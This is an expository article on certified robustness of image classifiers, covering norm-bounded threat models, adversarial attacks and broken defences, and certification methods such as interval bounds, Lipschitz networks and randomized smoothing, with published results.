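# Certified robustness of image classifiers and the attacks it does not cover

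## What does a norm-bounded threat model assume?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, are tuned by training on many labelled pictures. These classifiers do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can often cause a wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that nobody would notice. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration of a stated kind will change the label of a given picture. Usually the proof covers every alteration whose size is below a numerical bound.

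An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, measures 28 by 28 pixels and so has 784 brightness values, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Colour images have three values per pixel. The classifier computes a score for each class from this list and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Each image is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. An attacker looks for a boundary between regions that is close to a given image.

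Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for an image that the model classified correctly until someone changed it slightly.

The narrow sense goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label of their choosing, they searched for the smallest perturbation r (the pixel-by-pixel difference between the changed image and the original) that made the network assign that label to x + r. They succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two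 of the usual 255 steps in pixel value. On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while designed perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained from scratch on different pictures.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) approached the problem from computer security. One of its targets was a detector that flags malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so the attack only added them. Adding five to ten got malicious files past a simple linear detector almost every time. The same method turned a handwritten "3" into an image that a classifier labeled a "7". Neither target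 was a deep network, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to deep learning.

### Measuring a change

Biggio and colleagues also state what their attacker wants, knows and can do. Such a statement is called a threat model. For images, the limit on what the attacker can do is usually a limit on the size of the perturbation. Four definitions of size are common, and all are called norms, though the last only by convention.

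Take an image of four pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. An attacker changes it to 0.20, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.90, so the perturbation is (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0). Its l-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.04. Its l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes and comes to 0.07, and the l0 norm counts the changed entries, of which there are 2. Two other perturbations of the same image show how much depends on the choice:

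| Perturbation | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), a faint overall brightening | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4 |
| (0.50, 0, 0, 0), one glaring pixel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The glaring pixel is the smallest change in l0 and by far the largest in the other three norms. The faint brightening is the same size as the first perturbation in l-infinity and more than twice as large in l1.

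All images within a distance ε (epsilon) of an original form a norm ball around it. For an image of only two pixels, this ball is a diamond under l1, a circle under l2 and a square under l-infinity, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe in *SoK*, a survey of the field. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a usual l-infinity bound is 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031. On MNIST it is often 0.3. A bound above 0.5 would be meaningless, because an attacker could turn any picture into a uniform grey. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used three such norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to measure how much an image had changed, but acknowledged that none matches human perception perfectly.

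### The usual rules

In the standard game, the defender first trains a model. The attacker then receives an image from the same data as the test set. The attacker cannot choose the image, but may submit any point in the norm ball around it. Gilmer and colleagues describe these rules and doubt that they resemble any real security problem.

A norm-bounded threat model normally assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's structure and all its parameters. Carlini and Wagner call this assumption realistic because someone who can only send queries to a model can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute with full knowledge of its parameters, and then use the resulting images against the original.

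The attack is then an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's scores move away from y. The attacker wants the perturbation δ that achieves

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts at a random point in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the image back to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. (The word "descent" survives because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) For an l-infinity ball one step reads

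x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign ∇L(θ, x′, y) ),

where the gradient ∇L gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, α is the step size, and Proj clips every pixel to within ε of its original value.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the worst images that the attack can find around them:

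min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, a crude one-step attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. CIFAR-10 was harder. At ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack.

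These figures measure empirical robustness, meaning accuracy against the attacks that have been tried, so they depend on how strong those attacks were. The MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% under projected gradient descent with 40 steps from a single starting point, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that accuracy would not fall much further. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times for a handful of images, the losses it reached clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist inside the ball.

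### A run of broken defences

Some other defences failed against new attacks. An early example was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner designed three new attacks that succeeded on every image.

Some researchers then tried to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. One detector caught 98.5% of altered MNIST digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who took it into account succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger.

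*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces many of these failures to a common cause. It examines nine defences without proofs that were accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven of them owed their good results to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. An attack that follows the gradient of the loss stalls when the gradient is unusable, so the model looks robust even though adversarial examples still exist. Attackers can get around this quite simply. If a defence first cleans up the image with an operation that has no useful gradient and barely changes the image, the attacker runs the operation as normal but ignores it when computing the gradient. Techniques of this kind broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the bounds for which the defenders had claimed robustness. Adversarial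 training, also among the nine, held up, with Mądry's CIFAR-10 network keeping 47% accuracy.

Researchers kept breaking published defences even after testing improved. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, a test against attacks designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from top conferences, almost all of them tested this way, and got past every one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

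Tramèr and colleagues also insisted that nobody could automate such attacks, because each defence needs a different one. Later results have weakened that claim. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and in March 2025 the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. In the conference version later that year, a group of agents working together broke 37%. Some of the defences already had published breaks, so not every success was new. Still, it is now riskier to rely on a defence mainly because no expert has yet spent a week attacking it.

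Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. Testing cannot show this, however many attacks fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the search for proofs of robustness as an attempt to escape a "cat-and-mouse game".

### What a certificate guarantees

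A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that the predicted label is the same everywhere in a stated set around it, usually a norm ball. Li and colleagues express the condition as a difference in scores. If the predicted class's score minus each rival's score has a minimum above zero over the ball, no point in the ball gets another label. The certified radius is the size of the ball for which the proof holds.

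Suppose that a classifier labels the four-pixel image "bright" if its pixel values add up to more than 2, and "dark" otherwise. The values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 add up to 2.30. If no pixel changes by as much as 0.075, the sum falls by less than 0.30 and the label stays "bright", so the certified l-infinity radius is 0.075. (For l2 it is 0.15 and for l1 it is 0.30.) This holds for any attack that stays within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a real network, the smallest change that alters the label is much harder to find. Practical methods instead give a safe underestimate or, in the case of Cohen and colleagues, a guarantee that holds with a stated high probability. When such a method fails to certify an image, an adversarial example may exist nearby, or the method's estimate may be too low.

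To grade a whole classifier, researchers report certified accuracy: the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate at a chosen radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached these figures on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the best setting for each radius:

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
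| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of one pixel value from black to white, or of a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

For a given model and ball, the true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, apart from the small chance of error in probabilistic methods, and at most the empirical robustness. These two bounds can be far apart. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool with no way to prove it. A simple linear classifier has an exact certificate for every input, but the certified radii may be tiny.

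A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues put it, a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the ball. If the right answer for the four-pixel image is "dark", the certificate for "bright" is just as valid. Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, but only because the testers know the true labels. A user who receives a new image with a certificate has no true label to check it against.

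A certificate also does not show that the image is untouched. Suppose the original pixel values were 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, which add up to 1.90 and earn the label "dark". An attacker brightens every pixel by 0.10 and submits the result, which is the image certified above, with its label "bright" and its radius of 0.075. The proof is sound, but it applies to the submitted image. It does limit what a weaker attacker could have achieved. If the original had been less than 0.075 away from the submitted image, it would have been inside the certified ball and received the same label, so the tampering would not have changed the prediction. In this sense, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), a user can trust a certified prediction with respect to the specified threat model. This attacker moved each pixel by 0.10, which is more than the certified radius, and the certificate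 does not show how much an image was changed before it was submitted.

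## How is a robustness certificate computed?

The four-pixel classifier was easy to certify because it only adds up pixel values, so one line of arithmetic gives its lowest possible score within a norm ball. A neural network alternates such sums with a nonlinear step, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Thousands of ReLUs turn the score into a surface with an enormous number of facets, and the lowest point in the ball could be on any of them. Researchers address this problem in three ways. Some calculate the lowest score, or a lower bound on it, for a finished network. Others build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly as the image changes. A third group adds random noise to the image many times and takes the network's most common prediction.

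### Calculating the worst score

Take an image of two pixels with values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker who may change each by up to 0.1. A tiny network computes two intermediate numbers and then the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus its rival's:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

margin = h₁ − 0.5·h₂ + 0.1

For the original image, h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.3 and the margin is 0.35. The label does not change as long as the margin stays above zero.

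Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The attacker can put x₁ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. So x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The margin would be lowest with h₁ at its minimum and h₂ at its maximum, which gives 0.2 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.05. This is above zero, which proves that no permitted change alters the label.

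The bound is too pessimistic. h₁ falls to 0.2 only at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, while h₂ rises to 0.5 only at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, and no image has both values of x₁. The true minimum is 0.15. For a permitted change of ε, the interval bound is 0.35 − 3ε and the true minimum is 0.35 − 2ε. Intervals therefore certify this image up to a radius of about 0.117, although the label is safe up to 0.175. In deeper networks, the gap between the bound and the true minimum grows from layer to layer.

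Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. While both ReLUs receive positive inputs, the margin simplifies to 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.35, and its minimum over the permitted values is exactly 0.15. Once ε exceeds 0.15, the input to h₂ can be either positive or negative, and no single straight line describes ReLU over such a range. The method therefore bounds ReLU with two lines, one never below it and one never above. If the input runs from −0.2 to 0.6, for instance, the upper line rises from 0 to 0.6, and at input 0 it gives 0.15 where the true output is 0. In the two-pixel network this overestimate has little effect, and the certified radius is 0.17. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, substitutes the lines backwards from the margin to the pixels.

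A complete verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. At ε = 0.172 the linear bound on the margin is −0.005, which is too low to certify the image. The verifier then considers the perturbed images for which h₂'s input is positive separately from those for which it is negative. In the first case the network is linear again and the margin is at least 0.006, and in the second h₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.156. Both bounds are positive, so the image is safe. Given enough time, this procedure, called branch-and-bound, ends with either a proof or an adversarial example.

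Complete verification can be slow because each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau and colleagues recount, and the running time of existing verifiers can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 data-centre processors per machine for complete verification, and the largest images in the study were 64 by 64 pixels.

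De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gave a verifier up to 600 seconds per image. A network adversarially trained for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 kept 73% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, a similar network kept 42% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified none of the images. Some of the uncertified images may well have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. But the verifier failed mostly because it ran out of time, and more efficient search has not solved this problem for networks trained without regard to verification.

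### Training networks that are easy to verify

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. It uses interval bound propagation to find a guaranteed lower bound on each margin, then computes the loss from those bounds. This overestimates the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training underestimates it by relying on the perturbations an attack finds. Minimising this overestimate pushes the network towards parameters for which even the pessimistic bounds give the right label.

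Training with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training with plain intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that a tighter bound responds less smoothly to changes in the network's parameters, which makes it harder to minimise step by step. CROWN-IBP compromises by using intervals, which are quick to compute, for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds only for the final margins. It still has to increase the radius gradually during training. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10 took 200 passes through the data, and the radius grew from zero to 8/255 over the first 100.

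Training on interval bounds alone produces networks that are easy to verify and not very accurate. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, such a network classifies 67.5% of clean images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 56.0%. The best current methods mix the underestimate with the overestimate:

loss = (1 − α) · loss on attacked images + α · loss from interval bounds.

The mixture is no longer an upper or lower bound on the worst case. This does not weaken the certificates, because a complete verifier checks the trained network, and its proof does not depend on how the network was trained.

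Melis and colleagues replace the first term with one that trains the network to imitate a teacher. They train the teacher adversarially, then train a second network, the student, to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean originals. The student scores 79.2% on clean images and 65.1% certified. De Palma also uses a teacher but trains the student to match its internal features, and gets higher clean accuracy (81.6%) but slightly lower certified accuracy (64.4%). The weight on the intervals, α, can be very small. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Lowering α raised clean accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy up to a point, after which certified accuracy collapsed.

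These refinements appear to help less at 8/255. Melis and colleagues certify 35.8% of CIFAR-10 images, only half a point more than a well-tuned network trained on intervals alone. SortNet, an architecture whose design limits how fast its scores can change, reaches 40.4%.

### Limiting how fast scores can change

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, computing a certificate takes one division.

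Put the scores of all classes into one list, and let m be the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up. The smallest change that erases m lowers the leader by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. The Euclidean length of that change is √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ can move the scores by at most L‖δ‖, so no perturbation shorter than

R = m / (L√2)

can change the label. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the certified l2 radius is 0.42. The same reasoning with a single score explains the four-pixel classifier's l2 radius of 0.15. Its sum was 0.30 above the threshold, and a sum of four pixels has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

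Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value, and a large margin alone does not guarantee a large robust radius. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. A standard 56-layer network gives the image a margin of 10.2, but that margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

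The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The product can be far higher than the network's true constant, since the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of over 600 million, and dividing by that makes the certified radius too small to be useful.

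Designers therefore limit every layer to stretching differences between inputs by a factor of at most 1. A layer within this limit may still shrink those differences. If each of 32 layers kept 90% of the difference between two images, only 3% would remain at the end, and the margins would be tiny. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it rotates or reflects its input and preserves all lengths, so the bound of 1 is exact for that layer. ReLU also loses differences, because it replaces negative numbers with zero, so many of these networks use operations such as sorting or the absolute value instead.

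Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which until recently limited the networks to modest sizes. An ordinary training step adds a correction to the matrix, so the matrix stops being orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A, and computing this exponential is slow. But large networks learn in small steps, and for a small enough step the first terms of the exponential's series, I + A + A²/2, are nearly exact. The small errors add up, so the training procedure replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

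The other obstacle was convolution, which most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. It moves a quarter of its channels by one position, split equally among four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the results. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

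These changes allowed LipNeXt to grow to two billion parameters, while its best-known predecessors for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million. At an l2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), it certifies 41.2% of ImageNet, with 57.0% accuracy on clean images. A predecessor with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% at this radius with the help of additional generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. A separate LipNeXt model trained for radius 1 certifies 22.4%, with 41.0% clean accuracy, a large advance on the previous 14.2%.

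In experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as layer width quadrupled, with no sign of levelling off. More training data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. The approach also excludes the standard transformer, the architecture behind most large AI models, because its attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified in this way at comparable radii.

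### Voting under random noise

Randomized smoothing sidesteps the inner workings of the network altogether. It starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues define a new, smoothed classifier that adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c for which P[ f(x + noise) = c ] is largest.

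The certificate applies to g and not to f, so whoever wants the guarantee has to use g for predictions as well.

To see why g is stable, let p_A be the probability of the winning class A, and p_B that of the runner-up B. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Some noisy images become rarer and others more common, and by how much depends only on how far they lie along the direction of δ. The attacker does most damage if f answers A on just those images that become rarest, which are the ones furthest back from where the cloud is heading. For a given p_A, then, the worst possible f answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and B on the other. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.)

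Along that one direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A to have probability p_A, the boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the image. After a shift of length d it is d closer, so A still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). By the same argument, B's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). A stays ahead as long as d is less than

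R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f classifies 99% of the noisy copies as "cat" and 1% as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it an l2 distance of 194. But the noise is spread over all of those dimensions, and in the single direction the attacker chose, it is usually no more than about 0.5.

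Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. A typical procedure, in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, runs as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as A.
2. Classify 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. (Reusing the first 100 would favour whichever class had been lucky.)
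3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that exceeds the true value with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is below 0.5, abstain. Otherwise assume that B receives all the remaining probability, which simplifies the radius to R = σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The number of samples limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If the true p_A is p, the chance that all n copies vote for A is pⁿ. The lower bound on p_A is the value of p for which this chance equals the permitted failure probability. With 100,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. The maximum is 3.2σ with 10,000 votes and only about 4.3σ with a million. Increasing σ also raises the maximum, but the extra noise makes the images harder to recognise.

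Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security, and that lowering it requires many more samples. The first objection is fair where a single failure would be disastrous. The second is weaker, because with 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The sampling needed for any certificate is a larger burden than the extra sampling needed for a lower failure rate.

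Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that randomized smoothing takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. Their method approximates most of the network with a linear formula near the image, uses it to derive an approximate distribution of the votes, and samples from that distribution. This made certification nearly ten times as fast in general, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices. The paper gives a theoretical justification for the resulting certificates, but the votes come from the approximation rather than the network, so the guarantee depends on how closely the two agree.

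### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

The theorem holds for every base classifier, but one trained only on clean photographs classifies noisy ones poorly. Its votes are spread across classes, so the certified radii are close to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. A later approach, denoised smoothing, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as one base classifier, so the proof still applies.

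Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are excellent denoisers. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a procedure that Carlini and other researchers published in 2022. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a classifier. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the classifier predicts each class. Both models are ready-made and need no retraining. Carlini's group certified 71% of ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' earlier work. Diffusion models are still the preferred denoisers in recent work such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

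When the noise is strong, the denoiser estimates it inaccurately and produces images that differ systematically from the classifier's training images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this by training the classifier to account for these errors. On MNIST at radius 1.25, this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0%.

The share of images that can be certified depends on the quality of the proof as well as the classifier. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares smoothing with an older type of noise-based certificate that uses mathematics from data privacy. Two CIFAR-10 models had almost the same ordinary accuracy, 81.6% and 81.1%. At a radius of 0.05, the smoothing certificate covered 75.8% of the images and the privacy-based certificate covered 51.7%.

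### Costs and current results

A Lipschitz network classifies and certifies an image in a single run. Interval bounds take little more computation, while complete verification can take minutes per image. Smoothing needs tens of thousands of runs per image, and Hu and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested it on 1,000 images or fewer. Lipschitz and verification certificates are deterministic, at least if rounding errors don't affect the result. Smoothing certificates have a small probability of being wrong, but they work with classifiers of any size and design.

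The strongest results for the two deterministic approaches are below, with one smoothing result from 2019 for comparison. SortNet's figures are the ones Melis and colleagues report.

| Images and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet, l-infinity 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1% | 28.2% |
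| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, l-infinity 1/255 | De Palma | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 108/255 | LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, l2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, l2 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, l2 1 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

Certified accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. No attack can change its prediction, so its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, is 10% at every radius.

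Radii in different norms are not directly comparable, but a certificate in one norm implies a weaker one in another. If an image has n values and none changes by more than ε, the l2 size of the change is at most ε√n. Certifying an l-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 this way therefore takes an l2 radius of 0.43, slightly more than 108/255. LipNeXt would certify at most about 56% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, against 65% for networks trained for the l-infinity norm. On large images, converted l2 certificates appear to do better than l-infinity training. An l-infinity radius of 1/255 on full-size ImageNet pictures takes an l2 radius of 1.52. Cohen and colleagues (2019) used smoothing to certify 19% of images at an l2 radius of 2.0, so they would certify at least 19% at 1.52. De Palma's figure is 14.1%, but the comparison is rough because it is for smaller pictures, which are harder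 to recognise. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also counts converted smoothing certificates among the best available for the l-infinity norm.

On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, smoothing results from seven years before LipNeXt were already well ahead of LipNeXt's, and diffusion models have since improved smoothing further. LipNeXt's advantage is that it gives a deterministic guarantee with a tiny fraction of the computation. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two approaches by adding random noise inside a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 2. They report gains in certified accuracy of up to 7.3% over earlier methods, with the largest gain on chest X-rays.

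All of these methods certify far fewer images than attacks fail to break. The best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 keeps 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255, according to Brau and colleagues, compared with SortNet's certified accuracy of 40%. The adversarially trained network was trained on 300 million generated images. Some of the gap may be due to attacks nobody has found yet. But De Palma's teacher networks suggest that much of it is due to the proof methods, which work well only on networks built or trained to suit them.

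Zhang and colleagues make certification less demanding by guaranteeing only that the system will reject an image whose label an attack has changed, not that it will classify the image correctly. If a small perturbation changes an image's label, the altered image must lie close to a decision boundary, so its margin must be small. A detector that rejects every image with a margin below √2·L·ε therefore catches every successful attack of size ε or less. The detector also rejects many clean images. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose Lipschitz constant L Zhang and colleagues could only estimate, one version rejected 93.6% of clean images at ε = 0.5. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

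## Does a small norm mean the same picture?

A user wants the classifier to keep its label for every image that shows the same thing as the original. A certificate covers a norm ball around the original, which only approximates that set of images. The ball can leave out images with changes that no viewer would mind, and it can include images that show something else.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

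Converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius means dividing it by the square root of the number of values, which is √150,528 = 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An l2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of 1/388, or 0.66/255. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so no other image that such a file could hold lies within this l-infinity radius. A change of 8/255 in every value has an l2 size of 12.2, four times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results.

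Other norms convert in a similar way. The lp norm of a perturbation δ with n values is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the l1 and l2 norms, and as p grows the result approaches the largest single change, which is the l-infinity norm. For any two of these norms with p smaller than q,

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ n^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q.

For p < q, a certified lp radius of r implies an lq radius of r / n^(1/p − 1/q). In the opposite direction, a certified lq radius of r implies an lp radius of r, but this is a much weaker guarantee. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.03, because an attacker could concentrate the whole l2 perturbation on one value.

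Now suppose the image has a sharp vertical edge, black on one side and white on the other, and somebody moves the edge by one pixel. One column of 224 pixels switches between black and white, so 672 values change by 1 each. The l2 size of the change is √672 = 25.9. Its l-infinity size is 1, the largest possible. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. A softer edge reduces the cost, but not by enough:

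| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 0.66/255 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| An edge that fades over ten pixels moves by one pixel | 0.10 | 8.2 |
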